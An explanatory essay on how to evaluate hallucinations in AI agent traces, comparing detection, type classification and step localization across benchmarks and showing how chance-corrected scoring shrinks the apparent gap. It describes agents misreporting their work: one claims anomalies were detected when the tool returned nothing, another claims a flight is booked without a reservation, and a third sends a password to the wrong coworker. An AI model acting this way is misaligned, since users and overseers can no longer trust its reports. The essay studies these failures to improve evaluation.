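# Why detecting a hallucination is easier than naming its type or finding its location, and how evaluations should score all three

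## What does it mean to detect, classify and locate a hallucination?

A hallucination is content that a language model generates but that its evidence, its task or the facts do not support. Researchers first used the word for single pieces of text, such as a machine translation unrelated to its source. Language models now also work as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, call tools such as a search engine or a database, and read the results before continuing. The full record of such a run is called a trace, and an invented claim can enter it well before the final answer.

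Checking a trace for hallucinations involves three tasks. Detection means deciding whether the trace contains a hallucination. Classification means naming its type, or types, from a defined list called a taxonomy. Localization means identifying the step or passage where the hallucination appears or began. Badave, Borse and colleagues compared human and machine labels on agent traces from industrial maintenance in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) and concluded that detection is easier than classification. How far that conclusion can be trusted depends partly on what counts as a hallucination and who decides.

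### How a trace is built

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a pattern that many agents still follow. The model first writes a thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language and only adds to the text that the model reads next. It then writes an action, which reaches outside the model, typically by calling a tool. The tool's reply is the observation. In the paper's question-answering experiments, the model could only search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. One round of thought, action and observation is a step, and a trace is the list of steps in order.

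So a trace mixes text from two sources. The model generates the thoughts and actions, while the observations normally come from outside. If a broken sensor sends a wrong reading and the agent repeats it faithfully, the sensor is at fault. In larger systems, several agents share one trace, each with its own tools and role, and a coordinating program decides which one runs next. The next agent may treat an earlier agent's mistake as fact. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists this spread of errors across steps among the main differences between hallucinations in agents and those in single answers.

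The last message in a trace needs particular care. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked even though the airline's database has no reservation.

### What counts as a hallucination

For single answers, Lin and colleagues follow earlier surveys in distinguishing factuality hallucinations, which conflict with checkable facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input. An answer can be one kind of hallucination without being the other. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine giving a model a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then asking where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address,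 which is true but contradicts the passage.

They propose fixing three things before calling anything a hallucination: a reference world (what is true for the task), a view (how much of that world the model had access to) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. A claim that nobody can settle counts as unknown, which does not automatically make it a hallucination.

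Badave and colleagues apply a stricter test to traces. They compare the thought or action that an agent generated at step *t* with the evidence so far (every observation from step 1 to step *t* − 1), the task specification, and the agent's assigned role. If it is inconsistent with any of these, the step contains a hallucination. Consistency with the evidence requires that the evidence contain or entail every entity, value and claim, so an unsupported guess fails even if it later turns out to be right. One hallucinated step makes the whole trace count as hallucinated.

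*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea and treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. In one case, an agent has to message two coworkers about their passwords. Its click on the second coworker's name fails, so the page still shows the first conversation. The agent acts as though the click had worked and sends the second coworker's password to the first. The failed click is an ordinary mistake, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to limited knowledge of web pages. The agent's belief that the click succeeded is a hallucination because the page showed otherwise.

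Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a different definition in *AgentHallu*, where a trace is hallucinated if its final answer differs from the correct one. They exclude runs that end without an answer, reasoning that such failures are easy to spot. Their taxonomy of hallucinations includes calling an irrelevant tool. The same run can therefore count as hallucinated under one definition but not another, so hallucination rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

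Some errors look like hallucinations but don't count as them under most definitions. The most common is a tool failure. Yao and colleagues treated tool failures separately from hallucinations in 2022, when they hand-sorted a sample of failed ReAct runs that used Google's PaLM-540B model. Empty or useless search results accounted for 23% of the failures, and invented reasoning or facts for none.

An honest report of failure is not a hallucination either, and it may be the right answer. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of maintenance questions about industrial equipment, including chillers, which cool water for large buildings and data centers. In one question, an agent is asked to forecast Chiller 9's energy use in the week of April 27, 2020. The chiller's power reading had been zero from April 20 to 25 because it was not running. A good agent retrieves the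 data, notices the zero readings and explains that it cannot make a forecast.

Inefficiency can also resemble hallucination. An agent that picks a workable but second-best tool has chosen badly without inventing anything, and Badave and colleagues told their LLM judge (a language model prompted to evaluate another system's output) not to count this as a hallucination. Their human reviewers likewise did not count repetition or self-correction by itself as a hallucination.

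### The Chiller 6 trace

Badave and colleagues print one complete trace from this benchmark. The user asks whether Chiller 6's condenser water flow had anomalies, for the same week and site as in the Chiller 9 question. Three agents handle the request in four steps.

| Step | Agent | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data download | It needs the sensor history first | Download a week of Chiller 6 data | Confirmation of a saved file |
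| 2 | Data download | It should check that the file includes the water-flow sensor | List the file's properties | A list that includes water flow |
| 3 | Time-series analytics | It will run anomaly detection on that sensor | Call the anomaly-detection tool | Nothing at all |
| 4 | Summarization | It will summarize the findings "based on the results" | Give the final answer | "Yes, anomalies were detected in Chiller 6's Condenser Water Flow" |

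The agents do nothing wrong in the first three steps. At step 3 the tool fails without returning a result or an error message. The summarizing agent then reports anomalies, when it should report that the check produced no output.

Its sentence makes two claims. The first is that the chiller's water flow was abnormal that week, which the trace neither confirms nor rules out. The second is that something detected the anomalies during the run, which the empty observation at step 3 shows to be false.

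The detection label for this trace is "yes". Badave and colleagues assign it two of five possible types (factual, referential, logical, procedural and scope). They call it procedural because the agent claimed to have completed the task without a valid tool result, and factual because the agent asserted an anomaly that no tool had found. A location label records the step and the part of the step where the hallucination originates. Here that is step 4, and most naturally its response, the label annotators use for what an agent finally tells the user.

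Even in so short a trace, the location is open to some argument. The invented sentence is in the field marked "observation", although no tool produced it. The thought just before it already refers to results that do not exist, so a careful reader might place the origin there. Step 3, where the trouble started, would be a less careful choice, because an empty reply from a tool is not something an agent made up. Suppose a judge returns "hallucinated, factual, step 3". It would get full marks on a yes-or-no evaluation for detecting the hallucination, even though it got only half the type right and chose the wrong step.

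The final answer alone doesn't reveal any of this, because it is fluent and names the right machine, week and site. If there really were anomalies that week, the invented "yes" would match the correct answer, and a rule based only on final answers would pass the trace as clean. If there were none, the mismatch would show that the answer was wrong, but not whether the agents had downloaded the wrong data, misread a result or never had one. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a guide for developers, similarly recommends grading traces because they provide more information about why an agent failed.

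### Who supplies the labels

Human annotators usually provide the labels against which detectors are scored. In the industrial study, they spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each trace and recorded whether it contained a hallucination, of which type or types, where it began, and their reasons. The file each reviewer opened also contained the LLM judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. Badave and colleagues describe the review as blind to that verdict, but the independence of the human labels depended on reviewers following the instruction.

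Liu, Yang and colleagues openly gave the ten annotators of AgentHallu more machine help. Language models drafted worked solutions and suggested where each hallucination arose, and the annotators verified the suggestions. A "human label" can therefore mean anything from an unaided reading to a machine's suggestion that a person checked.

In the industrial study, the LLM judge's prompt contains a definition of hallucination, the five types and some examples, followed by the user's question, an expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response. The judge returns a yes or no, a location, a list of types and a short reason. Anthropic says model-based graders are flexible and scale well, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibrating against human graders, who are slow and expensive.

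When a program defines the whole environment, as with a chess position, it can check each claim against the true state without anyone having to judge. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies this method to a dozen models. The strongest models made almost no mistakes about what they could directly observe, but still made mistakes about what they had seen earlier and what would happen next. The method requires a complete description of the true state, which maintenance traces lack.

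They do have a reference answer, which describes what a good response should contain. Patel and colleagues call theirs a "characteristic form" and treat it as soft ground truth, since many wordings can satisfy it. For Chiller 9, it includes the right machine, site, dates and sensor, and why a forecast is impossible. A judge can compare a final response with this reference, but it doesn't include where a bad run went wrong, so the only standard for type and location is another reader's label.

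### Measuring how well a judge does

Suppose a human and a judge each read ten traces. The human finds hallucinations in six. The judge flags seven, including five of the human's six.

| | Human: hallucination | Human: none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucination | 5 | 2 |
| Judge: none | 1 | 2 |

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right, here 5 out of 7, or 0.71. Recall is the share of real hallucinations that the judge catches, here 5 out of 6, or 0.83. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.77 here. It falls sharply if either precision or recall is poor. All three use the human labels as the correct answers.

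Cohen's kappa treats the two labellers as equals and asks how far they agree beyond luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The pair agree on seven traces out of ten, so observed agreement is 0.70. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each labeled at random but kept the same overall rates. Both would say "hallucination" 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the time and "none" 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

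The correction matters most when hallucinations are common. A judge that flagged all ten traces without reading them would have a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75, close to the F1 of the judge above, but its kappa would be zero. Kappa can also be much lower than raw agreement in practice. When Patel and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with human experts in judging whether agents had done their maintenance tasks properly, the model agreed with the experts 69% of the time, for a kappa of 0.44.

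The same arithmetic works for a single type, such as procedural hallucination, if we ask whether each trace contains it. Location rarely fits a yes-or-no table because a trace has many steps to choose from. For AgentHallu, Liu and colleagues counted how often a judge named the right step.

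## Do other annotated agent traces show the same gap?

Badave and colleagues concluded from 225 traces of industrial maintenance work that detection is easier than classification. Testing this on other kinds of work requires a dataset that includes both clean and faulty traces and labels the type or location of the errors in the faulty ones.

Researchers who study failures often keep only failed runs. Their datasets cannot measure detection, because a judge could answer "hallucinated" every time and never be wrong. Who&When, a benchmark of multi-agent systems, consists entirely of failed runs. TELBench, a set of traces from agents that do online research, has the same limit. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that TELBench's builders started with 2,790 annotated traces, about a third of them without a marked error, and kept 1,000 for the test, all with errors.

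*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores detection and localization on different traces. It tested detection on 376 coding runs, among others, and the best method on those runs had an 85% chance of ranking a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. For localization it used 126 failed runs from Who&When, and the best method picked the right step 45.2% of the time. The lower figure can't show that localization is harder than detection, because the traces, methods and units all differ.

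### Detection and location in AgentHallu

AgentHallu contains 443 hallucinated traces and 250 clean ones, which allows a fair comparison of detection with location. Liu and colleagues built it by running seven agent frameworks on questions from eight existing datasets, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use. About two thirds of the traces come from agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The average trace has 7.6 steps and the longest has 43.

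They filtered the traces in three stages. They dropped runs that ended without an answer and traces with only one or two valid steps, because those leave few places to look for a hallucination. They then had four language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) judge whether each remaining trace was hallucinated and name the responsible step, and discarded every trace on which all four agreed.

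This last filter makes the dataset unusually hard. It removed every clean trace that all four models judged correctly and every hallucinated trace on which all four found the right step. The same four models are among the 13 that Liu and colleagues tested, and judges would probably do better on ordinary traces. Three leading models had a detection F1 about 18.2% lower on AgentHallu than on three datasets of single answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the traces and the wider range of errors, but the filter would also have lowered the scores.

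Each model received the question and the whole trace in one prompt. It had to say whether the trace was hallucinated and, if so, name the earliest responsible step and explain the cause. It did not have to name a category, so AgentHallu has no classification scores for judges. Liu and colleagues measured detection by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and clean traces. They scored location only on the 443 hallucinated traces.

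GPT-5, released in August 2025, had the best detection score, 70.2%, but found the right step in only 32.7% of hallucinated traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, had the best location score, 41.1%, and scored 64.6% on detection. Random guessing would score 48.5% on detection and 8.7% on location, so part of the gap exists because location is harder to guess. The eight open-weight models averaged 45.8% on detection, which is worse than guessing, and 10.9% on location.

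Liu and colleagues tested the effect of more reasoning in only one model family, where it helped detection more than location. When they switched on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, its detection score rose from 51.8% to 58.6% and its location score rose from 21.2% to 23.5%.

Judges also did worse on longer traces. GPT-5 found the right step in 40.3% of traces with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Across the three models in this comparison, the average fell from 29.9% to 11.4%. Detection also declined. Random guessing would do worse on longer traces because there are more steps to choose from, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra material also makes the responsible step harder to find.

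The kind of error mattered even more than length. Liu and colleagues developed their taxonomy of 5 categories and 14 subcategories by reading 140 traces, describing the hallucinations they saw and merging similar descriptions. The table gives the share of traces in each category for which judges named the right step.

| Category | Typical errors | Traces | Random guess | Average of five proprietary models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
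|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | An invented fact in the plan, or a subgoal that doesn't fit the task | 67 | 9.6% | 26.9% | 25.4% |
| Retrieval | A bad search query, false search results or a misleading summary of them | 82 | 8.8% | 34.6% | 45.1% |
| Reasoning | A wrong inference or calculation | 118 | 10.3% | 54.9% | 64.4% |
| Human interaction | Incorrect information from the user | 73 | 7.4% | 47.9% | 50.7% |
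| Tool use | A missing, unnecessary or conflicting tool call, or wrong arguments | 103 | 7.2% | 11.6% | 14.6% |

The 11.6% for tool use is the average of the five proprietary models, not Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, although the paper's abstract gives it right after that model's overall 41.1%. Among the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on tool use at 19.4%, while GPT-5 scored 4.9%, which is worse than random guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges struggle to keep track of the environment's state as tools change it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when the agent had run conflicting tools in parallel, perhaps because the conflict leaves an explicit contradiction in the trace.

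### How closely the human labels agree

Before discussing their disagreements, AgentHallu's annotators agreed in 98.9% of cases on whether a hallucination was present, in 81.9% on its category and in 77.9% on the responsible step. At first sight, people also find type and location harder than detection.

However, the 98.9% figure for presence is weak evidence about how hard it is to detect a hallucination by reading a trace. AgentHallu's definition of a hallucination depends on the final answer, so annotators who had the correct answer only had to check whether the agent's answer matched it. The judges didn't have the correct answer and had to work out for themselves whether the agent was right.

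Annotators had to use judgment to choose the category and step, even with the correct answer at hand. Their agreement on both may be too high, because they worked from machine suggestions that could have steered them toward the same choice. All three figures are also raw percentages, not corrected for chance.

Annotators agreed most often on the tool-use questions, 92.2% of the time on the category and 85.4% on the step. The judges were worst at finding the step on these same questions, so unclear labels are unlikely to be the main reason for their poor results there. On the everyday assistance questions, annotators agreed on the step only 69.2% of the time, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings.

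### Type and location in TRAIL

AgentHallu does not show how well judges name types. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) provides labels for both type and location. Most of its 148 traces record a manager agent directing a search agent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web research. The rest record a single coding agent trying to fix reported bugs in real software, taken from SWE-bench Lite.

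Annotators marked 841 errors and recorded the category, evidence and severity of each. They also recorded its location as a span, such as one model call or tool call. Of the 1,987 spans, 575 contain at least one error.

Only four of TRAIL's 148 traces have no errors, so a judge that flagged every trace would be right 97% of the time. This makes TRAIL barely useful for testing detection, though it can still be used to compare how well judges name an error's type and find its location. Hallucinations are also only one small branch of its taxonomy, which has more than 20 categories and includes technical faults such as timeouts. That branch is divided into invented statements and invented tool results or abilities. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors.

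Reviewers checked the labels in 63 traces and changed between 5% and 6% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues read this as high agreement, but the rate measures how often reviewers changed an existing label, and most spans have no error to dispute. Two people labeling the same trace separately might well have differed more. Invented statements accounted for more than a fifth of the changes in each part of the dataset, which suggests that even trained readers find them hard to label.

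TRAIL uses three scores. Type F1 measures how well the judge names error categories, with more weight on the common ones. Location accuracy measures how well it finds the spans with errors, and joint accuracy requires the right category on the right span. In the results below, every judge read the whole trace in a single pass. The 2026 scores come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026).

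| Judge | Year of test | GAIA: type F1 | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: type F1 | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | 0.296 | 0.535 | 0.092 | Too long | Too long | Too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.389 | 0.546 | 0.183 | 0.148 | 0.238 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.434 | 0.292 | 0.146 | 0.504 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0.352 | 0.336 | 0.106 | 0.410 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
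| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 0.238 | 0.259 | 0.087 | 0.330 | 0.072 | 0.003 |

The contrast was sharpest for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench, where it named the kinds of error in a trace fairly well (0.504) but rarely located them correctly (0.070). Its joint accuracy was 0.014, so a developer who followed its reports would nearly always look in the wrong place, for the wrong thing, or both.

Trace length is a likely cause. SWE-bench traces average about 617,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), against 287,000 for GAIA. In the 2025 tests, scores fell as traces grew longer, and the correlation was somewhat stronger for location (−0.38) than for type (−0.30). Madvil and colleagues excluded 6% to 8.5% of GAIA traces and 23% to 29% of SWE-bench traces, depending on the model, because they were too long for the model to process.

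The type scores on SWE-bench may also slightly overstate how well the judges identify error types. Its traces contain about eight errors each, compared with about five in GAIA, so a judge that names a common category without finding an instance of it is more likely to be right.

The order is less clear on GAIA. Both 2025 models in the table scored higher on location than on type, GPT-5.4 did the reverse, and the other two 2026 models scored about the same on both. Location scores from the two years can't be safely compared, so the lower scores in 2026 don't prove that newer models got worse. Madvil and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of the judge's flagged spans that match a labeled error, while *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) defines TRAIL's measure as the share of labeled error spans that the judge finds. A judge that flags nearly everything would score high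 under the second definition and low under the first.

Another reason for caution is that Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks and ran these tests as a baseline for their own method, which judges spans one at a time and scores far higher. They also found inconsistent labels in TRAIL. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. Annotators put the error on the tool's span in some steps and on the model's span in others, so a judge that applied one rule consistently would be marked wrong on some steps.

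### Long traces with natural mistakes

The best test on newer models that compares detecting a mistake with locating it comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, September 2026). The paper introduced TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 traces from coding, computer use in a terminal and biological data analysis, of which 885 are failed runs and 538 are correct. The traces average about 31 steps, roughly four times as many as AgentHallu's, and nobody planted the mistakes in them.

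TRAVERSE covers all mistakes, not only hallucinations. To count as a mistake, a thought or action must commit the agent to something, be wrong on the evidence available at the time, and lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Many hallucinations would qualify, but so would a bad plan with nothing invented in it. The judge identifies the first mistake or reports that there is none, so each answer can be scored for both detection and location.

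Rahman and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At best, a judge located 26.8% of first mistakes in the coding runs and 32.3% in the computer-use runs. Accuracy again fell as the traces got longer. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, but every judge either flagged many correct runs or missed many real failures.

Human readers had much less trouble with location. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each trace, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.77 on whether there was one and 0.73 on which step it was. These figures are better evidence than AgentHallu's agreement figures because kappa corrects for chance and the annotators worked independently. Human agreement was almost as high on location as on presence, so noisy labels can't explain most of the judges' failures on TRAVERSE.

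The evidence about types is more indirect. Rahman and colleagues had two Gemini models sort the mistakes, which people had already located, into 88 categories grouped into 10 families. The models agreed fairly well on the family (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the exact category (0.30), so Rahman and colleagues drew no conclusions from single categories. The comparison shows that a finer list is harder to apply consistently, but it doesn't measure how often either model was right.

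### Planted errors

Planting errors in clean traces takes much less work than searching for natural ones, and the person planting an error knows exactly where it is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *TrajAD* to build a dataset called TrajBench. They changed one step in each of 31,742 good traces, had a language model continue from there, and paired each altered trace with its original. Only some of the planted errors are hallucinations; others are wasted steps or failures to stop.

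The scoring rule seems to produce most of the gap here. Qwen3-4B, a small open model with no special training for the task, scored 70.4% on detection and 5.5% on location, but a location counted as correct only if the model also described the error in words that resembled a reference text. In early trials without that requirement, location scores reached about 71.5%. The team concluded that models were often guessing the step without understanding the error. If so, the planted errors may sit in predictable places. The text comparison may also reject correct descriptions that use different words.

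A second experiment on TrajBench is more convincing because the scoring rule stays the same. The team trained Qwen3-4B on four kinds of task and tested it on a fifth, in which agents act in a physical setting. It scored 83.1% on detection, almost the same as a model that had also trained on the fifth kind (83.8%). On location, it scored only 38.3%, while the other model scored 52.5%. The model's ability to detect errors carried over to the new kind of task much better than its ability to locate them.

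*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest exception to the gap. Its dataset contains single replies that a model wrote after a tool returned its result, most with planted errors. The test set has 5,252 clean replies and 6,354 faulty ones. Without special training, GPT-5.4-mini scored 64.5 out of 100 for judging whole replies and 65.5 for marking which words were wrong. GPT-4o and Kimi 2.6 showed the same pattern. A small Qwen model trained on the dataset did show a gap, scoring 95.4 on the first task and 79.0 on the second.

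It makes sense that an error is easier to locate in a short reply than among dozens of steps. The scoring also helped, because Ivanov and colleagues scored the marking of words only on faulty replies whose error type the model had already named correctly, which removes many of the difficult cases.

People checked 500 of these examples. When a reply added unsupported content or left out required content, the checkers usually agreed on the highlighted words but sometimes disagreed about which of the two errors it was. So neither type nor location is always harder to determine, and type can be the harder one in a short text with closely related categories.

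Planted errors can also contain patterns that make them easy to detect. Ivanov and colleagues noticed that 99% of the replies offering help from a nonexistent tool ended with a question beginning "Would you like", so a detector could recognize the type from that phrase alone. They rewrote the replies and added similar phrases to clean ones. The problem was worse in one set of errors planted for CatchBench, where a simple rule could find the edits perfectly. Zhao and colleagues decided not to treat results on their planted errors as evidence.

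### What each dataset can measure

In this table, "yes" means that the dataset has the traces and human or planted labels needed to score judges on the task.

| Dataset | Traces | Detection | Type | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial traces of Badave and colleagues | 225, both clean and hallucinated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AgentHallu | 443 hallucinated, 250 clean | Yes, on a deliberately hard selection | Human labels, but no published judge scores | Yes |
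| TRAIL | 144 with errors, 4 clean | Hardly | Yes, for errors of all kinds | Yes, with some inconsistent labels |
| TELBench | 1,000 with errors | No | No | Yes |
| TRAVERSE | 885 failed, 538 correct | Yes, for mistakes in general | No, only machine labels | Yes, for the first mistake |
| TrajBench | 31,742 damaged, 31,742 clean | Yes, for planted errors | No published judge scores | Yes, but the score also depends on wording |
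| ToolHACE test set | 6,354 faulty replies, 5,252 clean | Yes, in single replies | Yes, one type per reply | Only where the judge has the type right |

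## How much of the gap comes from the scoring?

In most of these datasets, judges did better at detecting an error than at naming its type or finding its step. Some of that difference would appear even if the tasks were equally hard, because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess than one with eight possible answers, and a detailed label can be wrong in more ways.

### A finer label is never easier to match

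Suppose a judge and a human each label the same traces, recording whether each trace contains a hallucination, of which types, and at which step. If their full labels for a trace match, their yes-or-no answers must match too. But they can both answer "yes" and still disagree about the type or the step. So however good the judge is, adding detail to the labels can't raise the share of these traces on which the two labels match exactly.

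Badave and colleagues compared their LLM judge with human labels on 224 industrial maintenance traces, and agreement dropped from 78.6% on whether a hallucination was present to 52.2% when the types also had to match exactly. The two agreed on presence in 176 traces. Both found a hallucination in 141 of these, and neither found one in the other 35. They chose exactly the same set of types in 82 of the 141. Adding the 35 clean traces, where both sets are empty, gives 117 full matches.

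Badave and colleagues base their conclusion that detection is easier than classification on the traces where judge and human both found a hallucination but disagreed about its type or location. They count 32 of these, but their figures for exact agreement imply 59 disagreements about type alone. Whichever count is right, these traces can't show whether detection is easier, because the opposite case is logically impossible. Judge and human can't choose the same set of types and still disagree about whether there is a hallucination.

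The arithmetic determines the direction of the drop but not its size. A judge that always got the types right when it got presence right would have kept all 176 matches, so the 59 lost matches do reflect disagreement about types. But much of the loss comes from requiring five correct answers at once. On any single type, the judge agreed with the human on between 80.9% (procedural) and 90.7% (referential) of traces, always more often than it agreed on presence. If its mistakes on the five types were independent, it would get all five right about 48% of the time, which is close to the actual 52%.

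The subset argument applies only to exact-match scores on the same traces, so it doesn't apply to F1 scores, or to location scores that leave out the clean traces, as ToolHACE's do.

### Correcting AgentHallu for guessing

One way to allow for the different odds of guessing right is to rescale each score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect judge earns 100:

corrected score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

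This is the formula for Cohen's kappa with a different estimate of chance. For AgentHallu, Liu and colleagues report that random guessing gets 49.5% of presence labels and 8.7% of steps right. The table below applies the correction to seven of their judges, all released in 2025. It scores presence by plain accuracy instead of macro-F1 because location is also scored by accuracy.

| Judge | Presence | Step | Raw gap | Presence, corrected | Step, corrected | Corrected gap |
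|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 32.7% | 37.9 | 41.8 | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.5% | 35.0% | 30.5 | 31.7 | 28.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 41.1% | 27.7 | 38.2 | 35.5 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.7% | 36.3% | 31.4 | 36.0 | 30.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 33.4% | 32.7 | 32.9 | 27.1 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.4% | 19.0% | 36.4 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.7% | 21.2% | 31.5 | 6.3 | 13.7 | −7.4 |

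For most of these judges, the gap shrinks from about 30 points to less than 6. GPT-5 still has a gap of 15.5 points, and Qwen3-32B scores higher on location than on detection.

The last column is not a reliable measure of the gap, partly because step accuracy leaves out clean traces. A judge that calls a hallucinated trace clean names no step, which is scored as a wrong step. Judges that flag more traces therefore get more chances to name the right step, and their false alarms lower only their presence score.

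This explains much of the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their published accuracy and recall imply that GPT-5 flagged about 64% of the hallucinated traces and Gemini about 81%. Each named the right step in about 51% of the hallucinated traces it flagged. Gemini scored higher on location because it flagged more traces, but it also flagged about 52% of the clean ones, compared with about 17% for GPT-5. A stricter score would count a trace as correct only if the judge cleared a clean trace or named the right step in a hallucinated one. GPT-5 would then score higher, with about 51% of all 693 traces correct, compared with about 43% for Gemini.

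The correction also depends on which guessing strategy is used as the baseline. Always answering "hallucinated" would be correct on 63.9% of AgentHallu's traces. Measured against that baseline, Gemini's corrected presence score falls from 38.2 to 13.6 and GPT-5's from 41.8 to 18.6, both below their corrected step scores. That comparison isn't fair either, because the presence baseline always picks the most common answer, while the step baseline guesses at random.

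A well-chosen guess about the step can score well. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined AFTraj, a benchmark that asks for the first faulty turn in a failed run. Always naming the fourth turn was right in 25.8% of its 163 test runs, about half of GPT-4.1's score (50.3%). Nobody has published the equivalent figure for AgentHallu. AgentHallu's 8.7% for random guessing looks low, since a random choice among an average of 7.6 steps should be right at least about 13% of the time. The random guesser probably also had to guess whether each run contained a hallucination, and named no step when it guessed "clean".

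The correction is good evidence that the raw gap of 28 to 38 points exaggerates the difference in difficulty, but we can't use it to calculate exactly how much. Even with perfect baselines, getting halfway from guessing to a perfect score may not be equally hard on a yes-or-no question and an eight-way one.

### When most traces contain a hallucination

Human reviewers found hallucinations in 153 of the 224 industrial traces, or 68.3%. Answering "hallucinated" for every trace would therefore give a precision of 0.683, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.812. The LLM judge's F1 was 0.855, only 0.043 higher. It caught 141 of the 153 hallucinated traces, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 clean ones, about half.

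Kappa removes this advantage. The judge flagged 79.0% of traces and the humans flagged 68.3%, so chance agreement is 0.790 × 0.683 + 0.210 × 0.317 = 0.606. Kappa is then (0.786 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), or 0.456.

Badave and colleagues also report kappa for each type. In a scope hallucination, the agent acts or makes claims outside its role. In a procedural one, it skips a required step or claims a step that never happened, and in a factual one, it contradicts the data. In a logical hallucination, the agent's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, and in a referential one, it refers to something that isn't in the trace, such as an earlier result. The last column of the table gives a second check, calculated from the same counts. It is the share of traces with the label that the judge flagged, minus the share of traces without the label that it flagged.

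| Label | Traces with the label, according to humans | Raw agreement | Kappa | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 153 | 78.6% | 0.456 | 0.41 |
| Scope | 49 | 88.9% | 0.656 | 0.62 |
| Procedural | 95 | 80.9% | 0.613 | 0.62 |
| Factual | 65 | 82.7% | 0.595 | 0.62 |
| Logical | 21 | 89.8% | 0.211 | 0.16 |
| Referential | 17 | 90.7% | 0.176 | 0.14 |

The judge and the humans agreed better on the three common types than on whether a trace contained any hallucination. The two rare types show why raw agreement is misleading. Referential hallucinations have the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa, because both labellers found none in 201 of 225 traces, while the judge found only 3 of the 17 that the humans found.

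A judge can recognize individual types better than it recognizes hallucination in general, because a trace counts as hallucinated if it has any of the five types. The judge has five chances to raise a false alarm on every clean trace, and one is enough to make the overall verdict wrong. It can be fairly careful about each type and still flag half the clean traces. The subset argument doesn't rule this out, because a judge can agree that a trace has no procedural hallucination and still wrongly flag it for one of the other four types.

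Kappa depends on how common a label is, which makes comparisons between common and rare labels risky. The last column doesn't have this problem and separates the labels the same way. Sample size is a bigger worry. A standard approximation puts kappa's margin of error at 0.10 to 0.14 for presence and the three common types, and at more than 0.3 for the two rare ones. The factual type's lead over presence could be due to chance, and the other two common types' leads are only somewhat more reliable. Still, there is no evidence here that the common types were harder for the judge than presence. The judge had trouble with classification mostly on logical and referential hallucinations.

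Guessing can also do well on finer labels if the score gives partial credit. Xu and Gao looked at Aegis, a benchmark in which the judge must name every faulty agent in a conversation. Blaming all the agents every time earned an F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents counted, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. GPT-4.1 scores much lower under the stricter measure, but only that measure shows it doing clearly better than a guess.

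### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

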